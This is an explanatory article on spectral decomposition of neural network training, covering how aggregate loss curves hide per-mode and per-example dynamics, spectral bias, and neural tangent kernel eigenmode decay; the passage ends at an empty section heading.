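# Spectral decomposition of neural network training: what a single loss curve hides

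## What does a single loss curve leave out?

Spectral decomposition of neural network training is a family of methods that split a network's error into components and track each one during training. A neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output from an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the targets, the correct answers for a set of examples. The usual record of training is a loss curve, which plots the average error over all the examples at each step. Networks that make quite different errors can have the same average.

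### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The loss of a single example measures how far the network's output lies from the target. The aggregate loss L is the mean of these individual losses. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the slope of L with respect to every weight and then moves all the weights a short distance downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, ∇L for the gradient (the list of slopes), and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient. Training loss is the average loss over the examples used for these updates. Test loss, or validation loss, is the average loss over examples kept out of training, so it shows whether the learning carries over to new data.

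Two loss functions matter most here, squared error and cross-entropy. Squared error applies when the target is a quantity. It is the square of the residual, which is the difference between output and target. Cross-entropy applies when the network must choose among options, as a language model does when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network computes a score zₖ for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct option. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, plus a constant that does not depend on the weights.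 The constant is the unpredictability of the data, so even a perfect model of natural text has a loss above zero.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use cross-entropy loss, or its exponential, perplexity, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's figures for 13 models, with one value for each model on a fixed set of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after its first stage of training, but has drawbacks as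 the basis for a limit.

A bump in a language model's training loss may come from a batch of gibberish or from the model developing a basic ability, such as learning from examples in its prompt. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that nobody can tell which from the curve alone. Comparing loss curves also doesn't show whether two networks train in the same way, because networks can differ in loss but train equivalently, or have similar losses but train differently. In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues trained small networks with 5, 10 or 40 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Wider networks reached lower loss. To see whether they also trained differently, the researchers estimated the characteristic rates at which patterns in the weights grow or decay. The rates were similar for 10 and 40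 units but different for 5, although one of their statistical tests did not reach significance. They interpret this to mean that going from 10 to 40 units mostly added capacity without changing the course of training.

### Splitting the error into modes

A mode is one component of the residual, or of the target, in a chosen orthogonal basis. A basis is a set of vectors or functions whose weighted sums can produce any other of the same kind. It is orthogonal if the average product of any two different members is zero, and orthonormal if each member also has a mean square of 1.

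Suppose a network's residuals on two examples are 0.6 and 0.2. The mean squared error is (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20. The same residuals are also a weighted sum of two blocks, (1, 1) for the part that both examples share and (1, −1) for the part on which they differ. Each block's coefficient is the average product of its entries and the residuals, which gives 0.4 for the shared part and 0.2 for the difference. The squares of these coefficients add up to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, which is again the mean squared error.

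This is Parseval's identity. If r is the residual, φₖ are the blocks of a complete orthonormal basis and cₖ is the average of r·φₖ, then

mean of r² = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

The identity is Pythagoras's theorem with more than two directions. Squaring a sum produces cross terms 2cⱼcₖφⱼφₖ, which average to zero in an orthogonal basis. The squared coefficient cₖ² is the energy of mode k. If a researcher tracks only some of the modes, the energies of those modes add up to less than the loss, and the difference is the error in the modes left out.

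Work in this field often uses two kinds of basis, Fourier modes and eigenvectors. Fourier modes are sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency, with slow waves capturing broad trends and fast waves capturing fine detail. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix K if multiplying it by K only scales it, so that Kv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the blocks used above, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Any symmetric matrix has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. A kernel matrix is a symmetric matrix that records how similar each pair of examples is, so its eigenvectors form a basis adapted to the data.

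Two networks can have the same loss after learning different parts of a target. For example, a target might be the sum of three sine waves with frequencies of 1, 4 and 16 cycles over evenly spaced x from 0 to 2π, and energies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 1.00. If network A has learned only the slow wave, and learned it perfectly, its loss is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. If network B has learned both faster waves perfectly but its slow wave has only two thirds of the right height, its loss comes from the missing third. Energy is proportional to the square of the height, so that loss is 0.90/9, which is also 0.10.

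Over the left half of the range, A's average output is exactly right, and its errors are ripples around the correct trend. B reproduces every ripple, but its output there averages 0.28 below the target's average of 0.85. A user who cared about the trend would choose A, and one who cared about differences between neighbouring points would choose B, but neither could make that choice from the loss alone.

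Small modes also have little effect on the total loss. If A then learns the fastest wave completely, its loss falls from 0.10 to 0.09. B could get the same reduction by raising its slow wave from 67 to 68 per cent of the correct height. The curve drops by 0.01 in both cases, even though A has learned a whole component of the target and B has only slightly adjusted one. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) tracks how a target's energy is spread across modes with a running total, which for this target would be 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00.

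### Sudden drops and cancelling changes

Averaging over examples loses information about time as well. Suppose that the loss on one group of examples stays on a plateau, falls quickly, and settles on a lower plateau. An S-shaped curve describes such a drop:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(s(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here Δ is the size of the drop, s is its sharpness, and τ is the learning time, the step at the centre of the drop. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fit this formula to the losses of individual tokens in language models. The table below applies it to four imaginary groups of equal size. Each group's loss falls from 1 to 0, with learning times of 2, 4, 6 and 8 thousand steps and a sharpness of 2 per thousand steps.

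| Step (thousands) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Each group's loss falls by about three quarters within two thousand steps, while the average falls by 0.12 or 0.13 every thousand steps, almost in a straight line. With a hundred groups, each dropping within about a hundred steps, the line would be even straighter. But a smooth curve is not evidence for or against hidden drops. Four groups that all declined slowly together would produce the same average, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, says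 that most transitions are too small to show up even in the slope of the aggregate loss.

Real tasks are unlikely to be equal in size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple model in which the loss is the summed frequency of the skills that a network has not yet learned. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k², and the network learns common skills first, the remaining loss is 0.058 after 10 skills and 0.006 after 100. This is close to a power law, in which the loss falls as a fixed power of the number of skills learned. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the loss by only 0.00006, however abruptly the network learns it. The effect also appears in trained networks. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports that averaging the sudden drops on 64 small logic tasks produced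 a smooth decline.

So far every group has only improved. Losses on individual examples also rise during training, and a rise in one place can offset a fall in another. Suppose that the loss on one token falls from 3.0 to 2.5 while the loss on a second rises from 1.0 to 1.4. The average moves from 2.00 to 1.95, a change of 0.05, although the typical token moved by 0.45. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measure the cancelled share as

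D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

where Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i. In the two-token case D is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89. The change in aggregate loss equals the average size of the token changes multiplied by (1 − D), which lets one ask why a curve flattens. In language models with 14 million to 472 million weights, Mircea and colleagues found that D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during an early slowdown in the loss. That alone cuts progress tenfold. The average size of the token changes fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. Someone watching the curve would conclude that the models had nearly stopped changing, when in fact their predictions were still shifting a good deal and the shifts mostly cancelled. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* likewise reports sudden rises and falls on individual examples that aggregate curves often miss.

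### Which splits are exact

The aggregate loss is by definition the average of the losses on individual examples, so splitting it by example is exact for every loss function. Splitting it by groups of examples is also exact if each group is weighted in proportion to its size.

Splitting by mode is exact for squared error, but the basis must be orthonormal under the distribution that the examples come from. Suppose the residuals are again 0.6 and 0.2, but the first example occurs three times as often as the second. The mean squared error is now 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. The residual is still 0.4 times (1, 1) plus 0.2 times (1, −1), and the squares of these coefficients still add up to 0.20. The missing 0.08 is a cross term, which appears because (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an average product of 0.5 under the new weighting and so are no longer orthogonal.

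Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, use modes that are orthogonal under the data distribution. They study kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Their modes are the eigenfunctions of that measure (eigenvectors extended to a continuous range of inputs) under the probability density of the inputs. The cross terms then vanish, and the expected test error is exactly a sum of mode errors. On a finite sample, the modes are only approximately orthogonal. For example, two waves that are orthogonal over the whole range will typically have an average product of around 0.03 instead of zero on a thousand randomly drawn inputs. An exact split of the training error therefore needs a basis that is orthonormal on the training examples themselves.

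Splitting a change in loss by direction in weight space is an approximation for any step of finite length, because it relies on slopes that change during the step. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) adds a correction for curvature, which reduces the error but does not remove it.

Cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions from each mode. Parseval's identity depends on squaring, whereas cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For a choice between two options, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score of the correct option minus the score of the wrong one. Take two examples again, with margins a + b and a − b, where a is the strength of the shared mode and b is the strength of the difference mode. When a is 0, raising b from 0 to 2 adds 0.43 to the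 average loss. When a is 2, the same change in b adds 0.23. Because the effect of the difference mode depends on the strength of the shared mode, one cannot plot its separate contribution to the loss over training. Under squared error, a given change in one coefficient changes the loss by the same amount whatever the values of the others.

When the margins are small, each mode contributes separately to the loss. The loss for a margin m is then approximately 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8. Because this is quadratic, the average over the two examples is 0.693 − a/2 + (a² + b²)/8, which has no term that mixes a and b. As the margins grow, the approximation fails and the modes interact.

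The interaction affects how the modes evolve as well as how they add up. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses a two-layer network with no nonlinearity between the layers. With squared error and a suitable starting point, each mode follows its own S-shaped curve, independent of the others. With cross-entropy, the residual is the difference between the correct labels and the softmax probabilities, and the softmax generally mixes the modes. The paper gives a special basis, built from Hadamard matrices (whose entries are all +1 or −1), in which the modes keep their shape throughout training, but the strength of each mode still affects how fast the others grow. In this model, the two losses produce the same dynamics only while the outputs are small, or if training adjusts the scores directly with no layers in between.

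A researcher can still apply Parseval's identity to the difference between a language model's probabilities and the correct labels. The energies then sum exactly to the squared error of the probabilities, which is not the loss shown on the curve.

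## Which frequencies does a network learn first?

Neural networks usually fit the slowly varying part of a target before the rapidly varying part. Researchers call this spectral bias, or the frequency principle. Two groups observed it independently in 2018, at first on simple targets such as sums of sine waves. Later work has found settings where the order disappears or reverses, and at least one where the apparent bias comes from how researchers measured the error.

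### Response frequency and image frequency

The word "frequency" has two meanings for a network that takes images as input. Image frequency is how fast the brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a picture. A picture of a blank wall has only zero frequency, while a sharp edge adds high frequencies. Response frequency, which is the kind spectral bias concerns, is how fast the network's output changes as its input changes.

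*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s to illustrate the difference between the frequencies of the function a network computes and those of an image. Each image has 784 pixels, so the network computes a function of 784 variables. If that function has strong high-frequency components along one pixel's axis, a slight change in that pixel's brightness may change the output a great deal. The image's texture doesn't matter here, since a finely patterned image can lie in a region where the output hardly varies.

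The two meanings of frequency coincide when the network's input is a position in a picture and its output is the brightness there, because the function it has to learn is then the picture itself. Xu and colleagues trained a network on a photograph in this way, and it reproduced the coarse shapes before the fine detail.

### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, used targets with known frequencies. Each target was a sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network had six layers of 256 units. Each unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs and applied a nonlinear activation function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training ran for 80,000 steps with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts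 the step size for each weight. Every step used all 200 points, so random batches could not affect the result.

Every 100 steps, the researchers took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided the height of each wave by its height in the target. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random phases (where each wave starts).

In the first version of the experiment, all ten waves had the same height, and the network learned them from slowest to fastest. In the second version, the heights rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Because a wave's contribution to the initial loss is proportional to the square of its height, the fastest wave contributed 100 times as much as the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first, so the order didn't simply depend on how much learning each wave would reduce the loss.

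A comparison of heights misses one kind of error, because a wave can have the right height but the wrong phase. Xu and colleagues used a measure that catches this:

Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − ŷ(k)| / |ŷ(k)|

Here ŷ(k) and ĥ(k) are the Fourier coefficients of the target and the output at frequency k, complex numbers that record both height and phase. Xu and colleagues trained a network to fit the target sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, using one hidden layer of 8,000 tanh units (a smooth S-shaped activation function). The relative error Δ fell very fast for sin x, much more slowly for sin 3x, and more slowly still for sin 5x.

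Low frequencies are also more robust to changes in the weights once the network has learned them. Rahaman and colleagues took trained networks, shifted all the weights by a fixed distance in a random direction, and measured how much of each wave was left. Averaged over 100 directions, the high frequencies faded under much smaller shifts than the low ones. They concluded that a network needs finely tuned weights to express a high frequency, so such weights occupy a small volume of weight space.

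They also found that the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. In a ReLU network, the size of the weights limits how steep the output can be, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. This may be one reason the network learns high frequencies late.

### The shape of the data

Real inputs usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. To see how the shape of that part affects learning, Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on flower-shaped curves in a plane. As z runs from 0 to 1, the curve goes once around the centre at a distance

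r = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

where L is the number of petals, and L = 0 gives a circle. The target was again a sum of ten sine waves, now with 20 to 200 cycles around the curve. With more petals, the bias towards low frequencies became weaker and the task became easier.

A target can vary quickly along the data but slowly across the input space, and the variation across the input space makes it hard to learn. Suppose the target is sin(40πz), which completes 20 cycles as z goes from 0 to 1 around a closed curve. If the curve is a circle, the network's output has to rise and fall 20 times as the input goes round. If the curve is a flower with 20 petals, the same target equals 2(r − 1), a linear function of the distance r from the centre. The labels are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict which components the network will learn late.

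The result also held for classification. Rahaman and colleagues divided the points on each curve into two classes according to the value of a single sine wave, and trained networks with cross-entropy loss. At a given frequency, accuracy improved as they added petals to the curve.

### Measuring frequency in image data

A full Fourier transform is not feasible for images. Even with only two frequencies per pixel, a 784-pixel image would require 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶. Xu and colleagues devised two methods that avoid computing the full transform.

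The projection method looks along a single direction in pixel space. The researchers chose the first principal component, the direction along which the training images differ most. They projected each image xⱼ onto this direction p, which reduces the image to one number, sⱼ = p·xⱼ. Then they took one of the network's ten outputs, such as the one for a particular digit, and computed

ŷ(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ exp(−2πi k sⱼ)

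where yⱼ is 1 if image j belongs to that class and 0 if not. The same formula applied to the network's outputs gives ĥ(k), and the relative error Δ(k) follows as before. The researchers tracked it during training at a few frequencies that were prominent in the target.

They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST network was fully connected, so each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. The CIFAR-10 network began with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Both networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, and in both the relative error fell first at low frequencies. Other outputs and directions gave similar results, but the method leaves most directions unexamined.

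The filtering method covers all directions at once, although it separates only "low" from "high". It replaces each label with a weighted average of all the training labels, in which nearby images count for more:

y_low(xᵢ) = Σⱼ yⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ) / Σⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ), where G(d) = exp(−|d|²/2δ)

The high-frequency part is what remains, y − y_low. Suppose that two almost identical images have the labels 1 and 0, and that no other images are close to them. The low part is then about 0.5 for both, and the high parts are about +0.5 and −0.5. The researchers smoothed the network's outputs h in the same way and computed

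e_low = √( Σ |y_low − h_low|² / Σ |y_low|² )

along with the matching error e_high for the high part. The width δ sets the boundary between low and high. A larger δ averages over a wider neighbourhood and leaves only slower variation in the low part.

Xu and colleagues applied the filter to a fully connected network on MNIST and to two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a small one and the much larger VGG16. In all three, e_low fell much faster than e_high over a wide range of δ. They trained the MNIST network on squared error and the other two on cross-entropy, so the bias isn't limited to squared error, the loss that Parseval's identity splits exactly by frequency.

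The researchers also measured the distance between the network's outputs and the smoothed labels. It fell and then rose, and it turned earlier for wider filters, as they had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because a network that started from zero and learned every frequency at the same rate would show both effects. The result mainly counts against high frequencies being learned first.

To test the order of learning on MNIST indirectly, Rahaman and colleagues added waves of known frequency to the labels as noise. They measured validation loss against the clean labels. The lowest validation loss rose with stronger low-frequency noise but changed little with stronger high-frequency noise. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss dipped early and then rose. To find out why, they split the network's output into eigenvectors of a kernel matrix, which resemble sine waves of increasing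 frequency. The dip came at about step 200, when the network had fitted the true labels but had not yet learned the noise.

### A solver with the opposite order

Other iterative methods can resolve high frequencies before low ones. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″(x) = g(x), where g is a known forcing and u is the unknown solution. They built g from four sine waves so that they knew the exact solution and its main frequencies.

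A network trained to minimise an energy that is lowest at the solution of a differential equation got the low frequencies right first. The Jacobi method, a classical solver, got the high frequencies right first. It stores its estimate of the solution, u, on a grid and repeatedly replaces each value with the average of its two neighbours plus a term from the forcing. This averaging quickly flattens an error that ripples from point to point, but it hardly affects a broad error, because neighbouring points are wrong by nearly the same amount.

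On a grid of n intervals, each round multiplies the error in mode k by cos(kπ/n). If n is 1,000, the error in mode 1 takes about 140,000 rounds to halve, and the error in mode 100 takes 14. The basic method slows down again in the upper half of the spectrum, because modes k and n − k shrink at the same rate. A common weighted version avoids this and cuts each error in the upper half by at least a factor of three per round.

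Because the two methods have complementary strengths, Xu and colleagues combined them by training the network for a while and then passing its output to the Jacobi solver. Switching too early left low-frequency error that the solver took a long time to remove, while switching too late wasted training time on high frequencies.

### Starting weights and activation functions

For a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, Xu and colleagues derived how strongly each frequency affects the gradient. Apart from factors that matter less when the weights are small, the contribution of frequency k to the gradient for one unit is proportional to

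A(k) · exp(−πk / 2|w|)

where A(k) is the size of the residual at that frequency and w is the unit's input weight. If w is 1, the exponential is about 500 times smaller for k = 5 than for k = 1. If w is 10, it is only about half as large for k = 5 as for k = 1. Small starting weights therefore give low frequencies a large advantage, and large ones remove most of it.

The photograph experiment is consistent with this. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, the network learned the five main frequencies along one row of the picture in order. With a standard deviation of 1, the network learned them in no clear order. This second network still fitted the pixels it trained on, but its output at the pixels in between was very noisy.

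The activation function also affects which frequencies a network learns first. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and is zero everywhere else. They first analysed a simplified network in which only the output weights train. With ReLU, the ratio between the speeds at which the network's fastest and slowest modes learn grows as the fourth power of the number of units. With a suitably scaled Hat function, the ratio stays bounded.

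In experiments on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, ReLU and tanh networks learned the waves in order from lowest to highest frequency, but a Hat network did not. On a sum of ten waves like Rahaman's, a ReLU network still had a loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes through the data, while a Hat network reached 10⁻²² after 800 passes.

But these comparisons changed more than the activation function. In the three-wave test, the Hat network's starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, against 0.1 for the other two networks, and large starting weights can remove the order on their own. The ten-wave test also used different starting weights and learning rates. A test on a greyscale image is more convincing, because the ReLU and Hat networks had the same distribution of starting weights and the same initial learning rate. The ReLU network blurred the image, while the Hat network captured the fine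 detail.

### Where the error lies

Because A(k) multiplies the exponential, the order also depends on the initial error at each frequency. In *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, Zhai (2025) trained ReLU networks with 100 hidden units on functions defined on a sphere, where spherical harmonics replace sine waves. One run followed the usual order fully, and others followed it only in part. Zhai reports that when the network started from a rapidly varying function, it corrected the high frequencies first.

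Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "learned first". Zhai compares how much the error in each mode falls, whereas Xu and colleagues measure the error at each frequency relative to the target. Suppose a low-frequency mode has an error of 0.01 that shrinks by 10 per cent per step, and a high-frequency mode has an error of 1 that shrinks by 1 per cent. The first error falls by 0.001 and the second by 0.01. By Zhai's criterion the high-frequency mode is learned faster, although the low-frequency error shrinks ten times as fast in proportion to its size.

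The evidence for a full reversal is also weak. In the run with a target of zero, Zhai plots errors only for harmonics that do not vary with longitude. The starting function, sin(10τ)cos(10φ), where φ is longitude, has no component in any of them.

A network can learn low frequencies first, as usual, and still get the parity function wrong. Parity is the product of inputs that are each +1 or −1, so flipping any one input flips the output. Its energy is concentrated at high response frequencies. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten inputs. This sample contained low frequencies that the full function lacks, an effect known as aliasing. For example, a wave with nine cycles, sampled at eight evenly spaced points, gives the same values as a wave with one cycle. The trained network's output was wrong at almost every frequency, which the researchers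 attribute to the network fitting the false low frequencies first. MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't have this problem, because their true low-frequency components are far stronger than any produced by aliasing.

The same bias is useful when the true function is smooth. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct correlation functions, which describe how quantities at different points in a physical system are related. The networks were given only a symmetry condition, the function's behaviour near one end, and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions fit that information, but the networks came within a few per cent of the physically correct ones. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this accuracy to spectral bias.

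### Operator learning

Some of the most detailed recent tests come from operator learning, in which a network learns to map one function to another. The input might be the current state of a fluid, and the output its state a moment later.

In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, Heinlein and Taraz (2026) studied DeepONets, which consist of two networks. The trunk supplies a set of basis functions, and the branch calculates how much of each to include. To isolate the branch's errors, they replaced the trunk with a fixed orthogonal basis computed from the training solutions. The branch's squared error then splits exactly into one term per basis function, or mode, weighted by that mode's energy in the data. This let them check whether errors were larger in modes with a higher response frequency, meaning those whose coefficients vary faster as the input changes.

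The errors followed estimated frequency for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes shallow-water waves, and for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, but not for the advection–diffusion equation, which describes how a substance spreads while a fluid carries it along. For that equation, the estimated frequencies hardly differed between modes, and the test error was about the same in all of them. The network had overfitted every mode, and spectral bias doesn't explain why. Heinlein and Taraz also caution that their frequency estimates are heuristic, because they know of no reliable way to measure the frequency of a function of many variables from scattered samples.

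A mode can also lag because it contributes little to the loss. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, plain gradient descent made real progress on only about the ten strongest modes, while Adam improved about thirty. In artificial data with modes of nearly equal energy, the low-frequency modes had smaller errors. When some high-frequency modes had much more energy, the network was still slow to start learning them but eventually did. The total test error hid much of this. Under Adam, it levelled off, while the errors for individual modes showed that the network was overfitting the weaker ones.

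Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* that spectral bias sometimes came from how it was measured. They trained five models to solve Poisson's equation on a grid of 128 points for any given forcing. In fully connected networks, the final error was nearly the same at every frequency above the lowest few. At the frequencies where this error exceeded the true solution's amplitude, it also reached its final level at about the same step. But that amplitude falls as frequency rises. If the error is 0.001 at every frequency and the amplitude falls from 1 to 0.001, the relative error climbs from 0.1 to 100 per cent, even though the network learned every mode at the same speed.

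Some of the gap that Xu and colleagues measured between low and high frequencies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 could have the same cause, because they relied mainly on relative errors and low frequencies dominate in both datasets. This objection doesn't apply to the sine-wave experiments, where the fast waves were at least as strong as the slow ones.

Ainslie and colleagues also found a real difference in learning speed in Fourier neural operators, whose layers have separate weights for each frequency. These networks learned low frequencies first when the training forcings were smooth, because smooth forcings contain little high-frequency energy to learn from. They trace each learning order, including the Jacobi method's, to the matrix that governs how the error changes at each update. If a model's only weights are the heights of fixed sine waves, and those waves are orthogonal on the training points,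 that matrix has the same effect on every frequency, so the model learns them all at the same rate.

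## Why does gradient descent fit some components faster than others?

When gradient descent trains a neural network on squared error, a matrix called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) governs how the error changes at each update. Its eigenvectors are modes that the network learns at different speeds, set by their eigenvalues. This account is accurate as long as the NTK stays nearly constant, which it does in very wide networks but often not in ordinary ones.

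### The neural tangent kernel

An entry of the NTK measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, derives it for a loss equal to half the sum of the squared residuals. (Averaging instead of summing only rescales the learning rate.)

When the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the output on input x changes by about ∇f(x)·Δθ, where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. A gradient descent step is Δθ = −η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ), where rⱼ is the residual on training example j. Combining the two gives

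change in f(xᵢ) ≈ −η Σⱼ Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Θ is the NTK. When Θ(x, x′) is large and positive, the outputs on x and x′ depend on the weights in similar ways, so a step that raises one also raises the other. When it is zero, a small step on one example leaves the output on the other unchanged.

The slopes usually depend on the current weights, so the NTK changes during training. It changes very little in a wide enough network whose weights are scaled as NTK theory assumes. The output of such a network is a sum of small contributions from many units, so slight changes to each weight can add up to a large change in the output while the slopes stay close to their starting values. In the limit of infinite width, the NTK doesn't change at all. Researchers call training with a nearly constant NTK the fixed-kernel regime, or lazy training. In feature learning, by contrast,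 the network's internal representation of its inputs changes substantially, and the NTK changes with it.

### Exponential decay

The targets stay the same during training, so any change in the outputs is also a change in the residuals. With a fixed kernel,

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − ηΘrₜ

where r is now the list of residuals on all the training examples. In the basis of Θ's eigenvectors, each step multiplies the coefficient cₖ by 1 − ηλₖ, where λₖ is the mode's eigenvalue, and leaves the other coefficients alone. After t steps,

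cₖ(t) = (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ cₖ(0) ≈ cₖ(0) exp(−ηλₖt)

The exponential is a good approximation when ηλₖ is small, and it becomes exact as the steps become infinitely small.

Suppose again that two examples have residuals of 0.6 and 0.2, the NTK is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the learning rate is 0.1. The product Θr is (1.4, 1.0), so one step changes the residuals to 0.46 and 0.10. Their mean, the component with eigenvalue 3, falls from 0.4 to 0.28, or by 30 per cent. Half their difference, the component with eigenvalue 1, falls from 0.2 to 0.18, or by 10 per cent.

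The time for a coefficient to halve is ln 2/(ηλ), or about 0.69/(ηλ). The table shows three modes with η = 1 and continuous time.

| Eigenvalue | Half-time | Share of coefficient left at t = 1 | At t = 10 | At t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If each mode starts with a third of the energy, the total loss at these times is 0.64, 0.32 and 0.05 of its initial value. By t = 10 the loss has fallen by two thirds, but the slowest mode has barely shrunk.

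A higher learning rate speeds up every mode, but only up to a point. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the fastest mode overshoots by more with each step and training diverges. With the eigenvalues in the table, η must stay below 2, so the error in the slowest mode takes at least 34 steps to halve.

The labels determine only how much of each mode the network has to learn, and this amount doesn't affect the mode's decay rate. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that a network learned slow waves first even when the fast ones were stronger. A mode with an eigenvalue of zero never improves, however much of the target it contains. Every other mode improves fastest at the start, so a fixed kernel cannot produce the initial plateau of an S-shaped learning curve.

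### When the modes are sine waves

The link between eigenvalues and frequency comes from symmetry, and the simplest case is data spread evenly around a circle. The random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so in an infinitely wide network, rotating both inputs by the same angle leaves the NTK unchanged. The NTK therefore depends only on the angle between the two inputs.

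Applying such a kernel to a function replaces the function's value at each point with a weighted sum of its values around the circle. Because the weights depend only on distance from the point, applying the kernel to a sine wave changes its height but not its frequency or phase. Every sine wave is therefore an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its height changes. The positive and negative parts of a high-frequency wave mostly cancel in the sum, so these waves have small eigenvalues and the network learns them slowly. On a sphere, the same argument gives spherical harmonics as the eigenfunctions.

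Uneven data breaks the symmetry. Suppose the density of the data around the circle is proportional to 1 + cos θ. The kernel then acts on each wave multiplied by the density, and

(1 + cos θ) cos kθ = cos kθ + ½ cos (k − 1)θ + ½ cos (k + 1)θ

Each wave now mixes with its two neighbours, so pure sine waves are no longer the modes. Random sampling from an even distribution and a finite number of units each cause a milder version of this problem. Kalvankar shows that, for a fixed set of low frequencies, the error from sampling shrinks as 1/√n for n examples and the error from finite width shrinks as 1/√m for m units, provided the kernel stays fixed.

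### Learning times on circles and spheres

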